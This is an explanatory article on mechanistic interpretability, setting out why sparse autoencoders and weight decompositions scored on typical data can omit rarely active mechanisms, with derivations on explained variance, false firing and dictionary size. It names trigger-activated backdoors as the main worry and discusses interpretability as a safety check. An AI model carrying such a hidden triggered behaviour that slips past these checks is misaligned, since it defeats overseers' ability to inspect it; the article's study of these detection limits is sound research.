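# Rarely active mechanisms in neural networks and why decompositions trained on typical data can miss them

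## Dictionaries, weight decompositions and the argument about rare mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers usually begin by splitting a network into parts small enough to examine one at a time, and score the split mainly by its average error on ordinary data. Omitting a part that acts on one input in a million barely changes that average, so a decomposition may leave it out and still score well. This concern applies to both dictionaries, which describe a network's activations, and parameter decompositions, which describe its weights.

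### Weights, activations and superposition

The weights of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they change with the input. A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and each layer produces a vector of activations for each token, often hundreds or thousands of numbers long. The layer computes this vector mostly by multiplying the incoming vector by matrices of weights and applying a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged.

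Nobody can inspect every state that a neural network might enter. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) point out that the volume of possible internal states grows exponentially with the size of the model, and they see no way to search that space unless it breaks down into independent parts. Single neurons are poor candidates for these parts because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In the small language model they studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

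A likely reason for such mixtures is superposition: the network represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, usually as a direction. Elhage and colleagues studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) with a network that must squeeze $n$ features through a vector of only $m$ numbers and then rebuild them:

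$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b), \qquad m < n.$$

When many features are active at once, this network represents only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. As the features become sparser (fewer are active on any one input), the network represents more of them, with some interference between them.

A small example illustrates why a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features are sparse. Five features are represented in a plane by five evenly spaced unit vectors, and each feature is read off by projecting the activation vector onto its direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. A threshold slightly above 0.31 removes every false reading. If two features that are not neighbours are both active at strength 1, each true reading falls to 0.19,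 while the absent feature between them reads 0.62, so the threshold keeps only the wrong one. But if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about one input in a thousand, which is rare enough to be tolerable.

Real activation vectors have far more than two dimensions, so they have room for more features. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how toy networks pack features into nearly orthogonal arrangements as sparsity rises. The room is still finite. In a version of the toy model where all features are equally important, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a regime in which the network represents every feature from one in which it leaves some out even though the directions already overlap. A decomposition can't miss a feature that the network doesn't represent, so the argument about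 rare mechanisms applies only to what the network did learn.

### Sparse autoencoders

If features outnumber dimensions, no one can read them off the neurons one by one, and researchers have to learn the list of directions from data. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes a long list of numbers, most of them zero:

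$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i).$$

Its decoder multiplies each of these numbers by a learned direction $d_i$ and adds up the results, together with a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

The learned list of directions is the dictionary, and each entry in it is a latent. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together so as to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert \,\Big].$$

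Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used this form in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. The first term, the reconstruction term, is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second, the sparsity term, penalizes every active latent, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. Setting all latents to zero would minimize the sparsity term on its own, while a dictionary trained only on reconstruction, if larger than the activation vector, could copy its input through any number of arbitrary mixtures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reconstruction term as preventing the encoder from producing sparse labels that fail to preserve the activation. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest latents on each token.

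The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ denotes an average over the training tokens, and most of the argument about rare mechanisms follows from that averaging.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on a typical token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were "dead", which they defined as inactive over a sample of ten million tokens. About 12 million were alive.

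### Decomposing the weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed directly decomposing a network's weights, which carry out the computation that produces its activations. Their approach, called parameter decomposition, writes the weights as a sum of parts, of which few are needed on any one input. They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The storage may spread over many neurons in several layers, but they think a single vector in the space of all weights implements it. Removing that vector changes the output on inputs where the network uses the fact, and should leave the output unchanged on all others.

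Storing whole vectors of that kind costs a great deal of memory, since each is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) offered a more scalable version, and Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a further refinement to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

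Each term $U_c V_c^\top$ is a subcomponent, a rank-one piece of the matrix that reads the incoming activations along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. The remainder $\Delta$, called the delta component, is what is left of the matrix after subtracting all the subcomponents. A separate small network gives every subcomponent a causal importance on every token, a score from 0 (removable without effect) to 1 (indispensable). Training penalises both high scores and changes in the output when low-scoring subcomponents are removed.

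Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. They counted 9,972 of these as alive, meaning that their average causal importance was above one in a million. A typical token required 205 subcomponents.

### Features, latents and mechanisms

Two of these terms refer to the network itself, and two others refer to the researchers' description of it.

| | In the network | In the description |
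|---|---|---|
| Activations | feature | latent |
| Weights | mechanism | subcomponent, or a group of them |

A mechanism is a piece of computation in the weights that is needed for the output on some inputs and not on others. It may detect a feature or act on one, but it is not a direction in the activations. Templeton and colleagues, like many others, call the entries of their dictionary "features", which blurs the distinction between what is in the network and what the method finds. This is a problem here because the question is whether the network contains features or mechanisms that the dictionary or decomposition lacks.

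A dictionary's latents do not correspond one-to-one with the model's features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs on request, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. They caution that a missing latent does not prove that the information is missing from the reconstruction, since several broader latents may specify a thing jointly, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. One latent may also correspond to several features, or several latents to what looked like one feature. For example, the smallest dictionary had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that when two features always occur together in the data, no reconstruction objective can reliably tell them apart without further assumptions.

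How rare a mechanism is depends on the dataset. Its firing frequency, $p$, is the fraction of tokens in a stated dataset on which it is active. For example, one mechanism in a language model completes "import numpy as", a very common line in Python code, with "np". In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) located subcomponents specific to this completion in a 12-block model. Removing these subcomponents left the model unable to produce "np" there but barely changed its behavior on other text. The mechanism is therefore a real part of the network's computation, and it acts on a particular phrase.

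The rule's firing frequency $p$ depends on the dataset, even though the weights stay the same. Suppose that the phrase ends on one token in 10,000 of Python code, that Python makes up 1% of a mixed corpus, and that the phrase occurs nowhere else. Then $p$ is $10^{-4}$ on the Python files, $10^{-6}$ on the mixed corpus, and zero on Victorian novels. On a dataset that contains only those three words, repeated, $p$ is about one third if each word is one token. On the mixed corpus, even a subcomponent that captured the rule perfectly, with causal importance 1 on those tokens and 0 elsewhere, would have an average causal importance of exactly one in a million, which does not exceed the threshold that Bushnaq and colleagues set for counting a subcomponent as alive.

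In a less contrived case, Vigouroux and Sharkey also decomposed a smaller model with CSS, the language that styles web pages, as their target. They found subcomponents that fire often on CSS but seldom on general text, including one that is active on indentation in CSS but not in Python. Whether a mechanism is rare therefore depends on the dataset. In what follows, "rare" means rare in the broad, typical data on which researchers train most decompositions.

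### The argument

With these terms in place, the argument has five premises.

1. **Networks contain mechanisms that rarely act.** In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah observed that a dictionary with 13 million latents in use covered some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops there and could answer questions about street intersections. He reckoned on at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, hence at least two orders of magnitude more features, each correspondingly rarer. Rare features might even be the vast majority, he suggested, and he called them the "dark matter" of neural networks.

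2. **The training objective weighs each mechanism by how often it acts.** The objective meant here is that of the decomposition. Since it is an average over tokens, leaving out a mechanism that costs an error $e$ whenever it is active adds only $p \times e$ to the total. (The network's own training also averaged over data, so it is a fair question why the network should have learned what the decomposition then misses.)

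3. **With limited parts and limited data, the rarest mechanisms get no part of their own.** A dictionary has a fixed number of latents and sees a finite number of tokens, and it spends both where they lower the loss most. Templeton and colleagues expect that a concept which appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with something like a billion alive latents before it received one to itself.

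4. **The usual quality scores do not reveal the omission.** Researchers typically report the reconstruction error, or the loss in the model's performance when the rebuilt version replaces the original, and both are again averages over typical data. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single satisfactory measure of whether an SAE is working and did not find one. Bushnaq and colleagues call good reconstruction a necessary but not sufficient condition for having found the network's mechanisms. A related blind spot has to do with size where this one has to do with rarity: according to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), accurate reconstruction of one dominant direction in the activations can hide substantial error in everything else.

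5. **An omitted mechanism can matter.** How often a piece of computation acts says little about what it does when it acts. The case that worries people most is the backdoor, a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular input pattern, its trigger, is present.

The conclusion is that a well-scoring decomposition is not evidence that a mechanism is absent.

This is a claim about evidence, and the ordinary rule for updating probabilities states it exactly. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that a network contains some particular rare mechanism, and $S$ the good score that its decomposition received. Then

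$$\frac{P(M \mid S)}{P(\text{not } M \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid M)}{P(S \mid \text{not } M)} \times \frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}.$$

Premises 2 to 4 imply that the first fraction on the right is close to 1, because the decomposition would have scored about as well with or without the mechanism. The score should therefore barely change anyone's estimate of how likely the mechanism is. Premise 1 keeps the prior odds from being negligible for rare mechanisms as a class, and premise 5 gives a reason to care whether the mechanism exists.

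A critic can therefore dispute the argument at several points. Networks may have few truly rare mechanisms, or the rare ones may share so much machinery with common ones that a decomposition picks them up anyway. A dictionary might be made large enough to include them, or some score might change when they are left out. A critic can also accept the first four premises but argue that whatever barely affects the loss barely affects what the model does.

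The latents and subcomponents that a decomposition does find may still describe the underlying mechanisms well. The problem arises only when someone infers that a mechanism is absent because the decomposition didn't find it, and how much this matters depends on what the decomposition is for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs do worse than simple baselines when the researcher already knows which concept to look for, and that their strength is in finding concepts nobody had specified in advance. Templeton and colleagues mention the hope that interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a check on whether a model that behaved well in training will continue to do so in use. Both uses depend on how complete the list of features is, the second more heavily. Templeton and colleagues write that their own list is probably orders of magnitude short, and that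 they have no estimate of how many features there are or how they would know if they had found them all.

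## How much a rare mechanism adds to the reconstruction loss

According to Premise 2, leaving out a mechanism that is active with probability $p$ and causes an error $e$ whenever it is active adds only $p \times e$ to the total loss. This holds under fairly mild assumptions. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the error is whatever part of the activation vector the dictionary fails to rebuild, so a rare mechanism enters the loss through the feature that it detects or writes. The SAE won't necessarily leave the rare feature out, because the penalty for including it may be just as small.

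### The loss as a sum over features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, derive the loss as a sum over features. They treat an activation vector as the sum of the features active on that token and make two assumptions. First, different features lie in orthogonal directions (or orthogonal subspaces, if a feature takes up more than one dimension). Second, each latent is specific to one feature: it is active only when that feature is, and it writes only into that feature's subspace. The reconstruction error then splits into one piece $r_i$ per active feature, with all the pieces at right angles, so their squares add:

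$$\Big\lVert \sum_i r_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert r_i \rVert^2.$$

The sparsity penalty is a sum over latents anyway. The loss on a token is therefore the sum of the losses that its active features would have caused one at a time, and averaging over tokens gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}] = \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

where $n_i$ is the number of latents devoted to feature $i$ and $L_i(n_i)$ is the average loss that the feature causes when it is active.

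Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate both assumptions. A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, so the first assumption rules out superposition. The second fails in feature absorption, for example, where the latent for a general feature does not activate on inputs that activate a more specific latent.

The factor $p$ survives without either assumption, though. Take a dictionary and add one latent for a feature with frequency $p$, leaving everything else alone. Let $G$ be the average reduction in loss on tokens where the feature is active, and $H$ the average increase on tokens where it is not. The loss then changes by

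$$\Delta \mathcal{L} = -\,p\,G + (1-p)\,H.$$

This only splits an average over tokens into two groups, so the directions don't need to be orthogonal. If they overlap, $G$ gains cross terms that may make it larger or smaller, but it is still multiplied by $p$. If the latent is inactive whenever its feature is absent, $H$ is zero and premise 2 holds exactly.

### What explained variance can register

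The usual score for reconstruction is explained variance. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, define it as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}.$$

Both the numerator and the denominator are averages over tokens.

Suppose that 100 features are active on a typical token, each of size 1, that their squares add as above, and that the SAE leaves 20% of the variance unexplained. The total variance is then about 100 and the mean squared error is 20. Missing a feature with $p = 10^{-6}$ adds $10^{-6}$ to the mean squared error, which is $10^{-8}$ of the total variance. Explained variance would be 0.80000000 with the feature and 0.79999999 without it. On a token where the feature fires, it makes up about 1% of the squared length, so missing it lowers the explained share from roughly 80.2% to 79.2%. That drop is hard to notice because the SAE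 already has an error of about 20 on a typical token.

Measuring the loss more carefully would not help much. If the squared error varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 5, an evaluator would need about $10^{14}$ tokens to estimate its mean to within half the effect of the missing feature. Comparing dictionaries with and without the latent token by token would be far more sensitive, but it requires a dictionary that already contains the missing latent. Retraining also adds variation. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find that scores on SAEBench, a standard suite of SAE tests, vary too much between runs to detect small improvements in design.

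The other common score, the network's performance on the rebuilt activations, has the same averaging problem. Expressed as "loss recovered", it is 1 for the unmodified network and 0 for the network with those activations removed. Suppose that omitting the feature raises the prediction loss by 10 nats wherever the feature is active, enough to turn a near-certain prediction into one chance in 22,000, and that the full scale from 0 to 1 spans 5 nats. The score then falls by two millionths.

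Missing rare features do have a measurable effect on the loss when there are many of them. In the illustration, a million missing features with $p = 10^{-6}$ would together lower explained variance by one percentage point. The unexplained 20% could therefore include anywhere from zero to twenty million such features, and the score doesn't show how many.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how well explained variance tracks the features that an SAE has found. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. The features' firing frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from $10^{-5.5}$ (three in a million) to $10^{-1.2}$ (about 6%). Each SAE had 3,200 latents, enough for one per feature. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of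 the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The fourth, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on each token, recovered 43%.

The sum over features helps explain how the scores could be the same. All the features in this test have the same distribution of strengths, so each one's share of the variance is proportional to its frequency. If their directions were orthogonal, the rarer half of the features would together account for about 0.7% of the variance, and the rarest 57%, as many as the best SAE missed, would account for about 1.4%.

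But rarity can't be the whole explanation. In a companion test, Korznikov and colleagues gave every feature the same frequency, 0.625%. Three of the four SAEs recovered almost nothing (one found 3 features out of 3,200) while explaining about 67% of the variance. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. Most of the methods failed even without any rare features because 20 features were active at once in only 100 dimensions. The TopK SAE's drop from 99.9% in this test to 43% in the other is the clearest sign of the effect of frequency.

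Explained variance can also improve without an SAE learning the true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a larger artificial test with 16,384 features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, in 768 dimensions. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best fit what remains of the vector, improved their reconstructions by exploiting chance overlaps between directions, without learning the true features. Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained so that the first few latents must give a usable reconstruction on their own, matched the true features best despite poor explained variance. The rarest features in this benchmark have a base frequency of 5 in 10,000, so it provides little evidence about features that fire once in a million tokens. On activations from real language models, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with some components held at or near random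 starting values reached an explained variance of 0.79, compared with 0.85 for fully trained ones.

### Why rarity alone does not make a latent unprofitable

Leaving out a rare feature adds to the loss, even if only slightly. An SAE that minimized the loss perfectly would therefore include the feature unless using a latent for it increased the loss elsewhere by at least as much.

In the simplest case that Michaud and colleagues consider, a feature has size 1 whenever it is active. Without a latent, it causes a loss of 1 on those tokens. With a latent, the SAE can rebuild it perfectly and pays only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. The latent therefore saves

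$$p \cdot 1 - p \cdot \lambda = p\,(1 - \lambda).$$

The benefit and the penalty both occur only when the feature is active, so $p$ multiplies both and doesn't affect which is larger. If $\lambda$ is less than 1, the benefit exceeds the penalty whether $p$ is $0.1$ or $10^{-12}$. With unlimited latents and data, the best dictionary in this model has a latent for every feature.

The strength of a feature does matter. Suppose that its size is $a$ and that the latent, whose decoder direction has length 1, responds with strength $f$. The loss on a token where the feature is active is $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. The saving is then

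$$p\,\Big(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Big)^2 \qquad \text{if } a > \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

and zero otherwise. A feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ is not worth a latent even if it is active on every second token, while a stronger one is worth a latent at any frequency.

Much the same thing happens in TopK SAEs, although they have no $\lambda$. A latent takes one of the $K$ places only on tokens where it fires, and there it displaces the weakest of the other latents. Both the gain in reconstruction and the displacement therefore occur on a fraction $p$ of tokens.

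Premise 2 is therefore correct about the size of the contribution, but it does not by itself explain why an SAE would omit a rare feature. The explanation has to involve some obstacle that doesn't shrink in proportion to $p$. There are several, including the limits on latents and data in premise 3. Training can also fail. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a latent that activates too rarely receives almost no gradient signal and may go permanently silent. Weight decay, where researchers use it, shrinks a latent's weights at every step whether or not its feature has appeared.

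More latents and more data would ease these problems but would not remove the harm from false firing, which comes from how an SAE detects features.

### False firing on common inputs

A latent fires falsely when it is active although its feature is absent. This is the term $(1-p)H$ in the formula above, and for a rare feature nearly all tokens fall into that group. Let $q$ be the fraction of those tokens on which the latent fires, and $C$ the average cost when it does. Adding the latent lowers the loss only if

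$$(1-p)\,q\,C < p\,G.$$

If a false firing raises the loss about as much as a true firing lowers it, the latent reduces the average loss only when $q$ is below about $p$. For a feature with $p = 10^{-6}$, this allows roughly one false firing per million tokens.

False firings come from interference between features in superposition. Every other active feature that overlaps with the latent's direction adds a little to its reading, and the sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately Gaussian. Chen and colleagues use the same approximation in their theory, where a latent's bias alone determines how often it fires.

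Suppose the interference is exactly Gaussian. Keeping the rate of false firings below $p$ then requires a threshold of about 4.75 standard deviations at $p = 10^{-6}$ and 6.0 at $p = 10^{-9}$. The threshold grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$, so a feature that is a thousand times rarer needs a threshold only about a quarter higher.

Whether the feature can exceed the threshold depends on its strength relative to the interference. If $k$ features of size 1 are active in random directions in $d$ dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With $k = 100$, that is 0.16 in 4,096 dimensions and 0.31 in 1,024. The table gives the share of true firings that would exceed the threshold in each space, assuming the same interference affects the reading when the feature is present.

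| Firing frequency $p$ | Threshold, in standard deviations | True firings detected, 4,096 dimensions | True firings detected, 1,024 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | 3.1 | 99.95% | 54% |
| $10^{-6}$ | 4.75 | 95% | 6% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 6.0 | 66% | 0.3% |

A latent in the larger space could detect a one-in-a-million feature nearly every time, while a latent in the smaller space would miss almost half the occurrences of a one-in-a-thousand feature. False firing is therefore a serious obstacle in crowded spaces but a fairly mild one in less crowded spaces, at least for features with frequencies down to about one in a million.

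The assumption that a false firing adds as much loss as a true one removes is rough. In a ReLU SAE, most false firings barely exceed the threshold, so they tend to add little loss. But the threshold is not very sensitive to this assumption. At $p = 10^{-6}$, allowing ten times as many false firings lowers it by only half a standard deviation.

The Gaussian assumption is more doubtful, because it suits many small overlaps but not a single large one. Suppose the rare feature has $p = 10^{-6}$ in the 4,096-dimensional example, and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the direction of a common feature of size 1 that is active on one token in a thousand. The common feature alone then raises the reading to the threshold, and the latent fires falsely on about half of the tokens where the common feature is active, or about 500 times for every occurrence of the rare feature. The encoder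 could avoid this by reading along a direction perpendicular to the common feature, but the rare feature's reading would then fall from 1 to 0.66, and only about 30% of its occurrences would exceed the threshold.

Random directions are rarely that close together. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour is about 0.15. They estimate that a billion features would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. But the features of real networks are not random. A rare feature is often a special case of a common one, and related concepts may well have similar directions.

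The same calculation roughly fits what Korznikov and colleagues found. With 20 features of size 1 active in 100 dimensions, the interference has a standard deviation of 0.45, so a feature's size is only 2.2 times that. A latent with its threshold at the feature's full strength would miss half the true firings and fire falsely on about 1.3% of tokens. More than four fifths of the features in the first test fire less often than that, as do all of those in the second, where every feature fires on 0.625% of tokens. TopK SAEs did much better than this estimate suggests. They have no fixed threshold, since a latent only has to rank above others on the same token. Korznikov and colleagues also say that the hard limit on the number of active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions.

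### What recovery theorems assume about frequency

Several theoretical papers prove that an SAE can recover the true features under certain conditions. How well these results cover rare features depends on their assumptions about how often features are active.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact solution for the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that minimizes reconstruction error, assuming that all features are independent and equally frequent. Even this solution generally distorts the features. In one example, three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 share two dimensions, and the last two point in opposite directions along the same axis. The SAE recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the third feature disappears and the strongest looks weaker than the first. Full recovery becomes possible as the probability that any given feature is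 active approaches zero, because two features are then almost never active together.

The rarity that helps in this result is shared by every feature. The theorem doesn't cover a feature that fires once in a million tokens among others that fire once in a hundred, where other features are nearly always active when the rare one fires.

Cui and colleagues also propose a loss that reweights the dimensions of the activation vector, giving less weight to those that mix many features. Every token still counts equally, including the few on which a rare feature is active. In the experiments on artificial data, each dimension's weight is its variance, so a dimension that served only rare features would receive very little weight. The method did improve how well another language model could predict a latent's activity from a written description of it, by an average of 3.8 percentage points across the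 layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. This is evidence of clearer latents, but it doesn't show whether the method finds rarer ones.

Chen and colleagues allow frequencies to differ, but only within limits. Their training method adjusts each latent's bias directly so that it fires at a chosen target frequency. They prove that a simplified version recovers all the features, provided among other things that

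$$\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \geq \frac{1}{\mathrm{polylog}(n)} \quad \text{for every feature } i,$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the frequency of the most common feature, $n$ is the number of features, and polylog means some power of the logarithm. Every feature must therefore be almost as frequent as the commonest one. The same condition applies to their guarantee for a single chosen feature. Since they leave the power unspecified, the theorem gives no numerical cut-off, but frequencies spanning a factor of 20,000, as in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, are hardly what it has in mind.

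The condition is sufficient, but an SAE may succeed without it. Chen and colleagues simulated 384 features in 100 dimensions and made half of them rarer than the rest. With one target frequency for all latents, recovery dropped markedly once the rarer half occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the common half. The full method divides the latents into groups, each with half the target frequency of the one before. It still recovered a good portion of the rarer features when they occurred less than a tenth as often as the common ones. In their theory, a latent tends to learn a feature of frequency $f$ when the latent's target frequency is between $f$ and roughly $\sqrt{f}$. Such a latent fires more often than its feature occurs. Minimizing the loss might not favour this, but the training method imposes the firing rate. By this rule, a feature with $f = 10^{-6}$ needs a target below about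 one in a thousand, which a series of groups starting at 0.1 reaches after seven halvings, though the simulations did not include features nearly that rare.

The third result puts no fixed limit on how rare a feature may be. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, consider dictionaries with $m$ latents and rank the features by frequency. They prove that a dictionary recovers feature $i$ whenever

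$$p_i \geq C\,T(m), \qquad T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_{(j)},$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the frequency of the $j$-th most common feature and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or the number of features. The sum $T(m)$, the tail mass, is the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. The theorem assumes that the dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, that it uses as many latents per token as there are active features, and that no two features always occur together. If there are as many latents as features, the tail mass is zero and the condition holds at any frequency above zero, which agrees with the cancellation of $p$.

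The SAEs tested by Korznikov and colleagues had a latent for every feature and the right number active on average, yet they missed most of the features. This is consistent with the theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, which allows the latents' activity to be any sufficiently sparse function of the input. An actual SAE has to compute that activity with one linear function of the input per latent and a simple rule for which latents stay active. The theorem therefore leaves out the error added when latents fire in the absence of their features. It also requires directions that remain well separated even in combination, and 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions are unlikely to meet that requirement.

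## How large a dictionary must be to include rare features

A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, $N$, and a latent that represents one feature is not available for another. If there are more features than latents, the dictionary must leave some features out. A simple model predicts how rare a feature can be before the dictionary leaves it out, but measurements on real networks only partly match the prediction.

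### Latents go to the most frequent features first

Michaud and colleagues treat training as allocating $N$ latents among features to minimise the expected loss derived above. In their simplest case, the first latent for feature $i$ reduces this loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and a second reduces it no further. Since $\lambda$ is the same for all features, the loss is lowest when each of the $N$ most frequent features gets one latent.

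How rare the last of these is depends on how quickly frequencies fall. Michaud and colleagues assume a power law,

$$p_i = c\, i^{-(1+\alpha)},$$

where $i$ is the feature's rank, $c$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is positive. The loss that more latents could still remove comes from the features without one:

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\approx\; (1-\lambda)\int_N^\infty c\, i^{-(1+\alpha)}\, di \;=\; (1-\lambda)\,\frac{c}{\alpha}\, N^{-\alpha}.$$

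This loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$, which matches the power-law improvement that researchers observe when they enlarge SAEs. To find the dictionary size that reaches frequency $p$, set $p_N = p$ and solve for $N$:

$$N = \Big(\frac{c}{p}\Big)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a dictionary needs $1000^{2/3} = 100$ times as many latents to include a feature 1,000 times rarer. A smaller $\alpha$ increases this multiple, because more features then lie between the common and rare ones. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the multiple approaches 1,000.

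Nobody knows the true value of $\alpha$, but Michaud and colleagues offer two rough estimates. The first, which they call highly speculative, assumes that features are the units of computation a language model gains as it grows. In that case, $\alpha$ equals the exponent of the power law by which the language model's own loss falls as parameters are added. Published values of that exponent are 0.07 and 0.34, so a dictionary would need about 640 or 170 times as many latents, respectively, to include a feature 1,000 times rarer.

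Their other estimate comes from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google released for its Gemma models. They sorted the latents of two SAEs by firing frequency and measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 on logarithmic axes, which they interpreted as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. Under their own definition, though, the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be between −0.43 and −0.26. A slope that shallow can't continue indefinitely, because the number of features active on each token would grow without limit. But if it held over a factor of 1,000 in frequency, covering that range would take more than 10,000 times as many latents. They also warn that the frequencies of latents may be a poor guide to the frequencies of features.

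### Features that vary continuously can absorb latents

So far each feature has needed only one latent. Some features, called feature manifolds, may instead vary continuously over several dimensions. For example, a model might represent the time of the week this way, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, the simplest such feature. Each latent covered an arc. Adding latents divided the circle into smaller arcs and slightly reduced the loss, and this improvement could continue until dozens of latents covered the circle.

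An SAE can reduce its average loss more by slightly improving its reconstruction of a common feature than by fully reconstructing a rare one. Suppose a continuous feature is present on one token in ten, and one more latent would reduce its loss by 0.001 whenever it is present. That latent would reduce the average loss by $10^{-4}$. Using the latent for a discrete feature with $p = 10^{-6}$ would reduce the average loss by at most $10^{-6}$, so the SAE achieves a lower loss by using it for the common feature.

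To see what this does to a whole dictionary, Michaud and colleagues let the loss on every feature fall as $n_i^{-\beta}$, where $n_i$ is the number of latents it receives. At the best allocation, one more latent saves the same amount wherever it goes. The saving is proportional to $p_i\, n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$, so

$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

Let $D$ be the number of features that receive at least one latent. The outcome depends on whether $\alpha$ or $\beta$ is larger.

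| | Features found | Loss falls as |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha < \beta$ | $D \propto N$ | $N^{-\alpha}$ |
| $\beta < \alpha$ | $D \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$ | $N^{-\beta}$ |

If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, refining a feature soon stops being worthwhile, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary. If $\beta$ is smaller, the common features keep absorbing latents, and the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. The number of latents needed to reach features of frequency $p$ then grows as $p^{-1/(1+\beta)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, reaching a feature 1,000 times rarer takes about 720 times as many latents, instead of the 100 times that proportional growth would require.

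The loss follows a power law in both cases, so a smooth improvement with size doesn't show which one applies.

A single continuous feature may be enough to make a dictionary miss rare features. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which only the most frequent feature was continuous, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a much smaller $\beta$. Of 100 million latents, about 97 million went to that feature, and the dictionary included only 3 million features. By the power law, the rarest feature it included was about 190 times as common as the rarest it could have included with one latent per feature.

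Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs behave this way, although they leave the question open. The slow improvement that causes the problem appeared when they trained SAEs on points at a fixed distance from the origin. On spheres of six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was about 0.05, and on higher-dimensional spheres the SAEs could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. But real features also vary in intensity. When the points' distance from the origin varied from 0.5 to 2, the improvement stopped at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. An SAE that behaved like this would use perhaps a dozen latents for a six-dimensional feature, a small fraction of a dictionary of millions.

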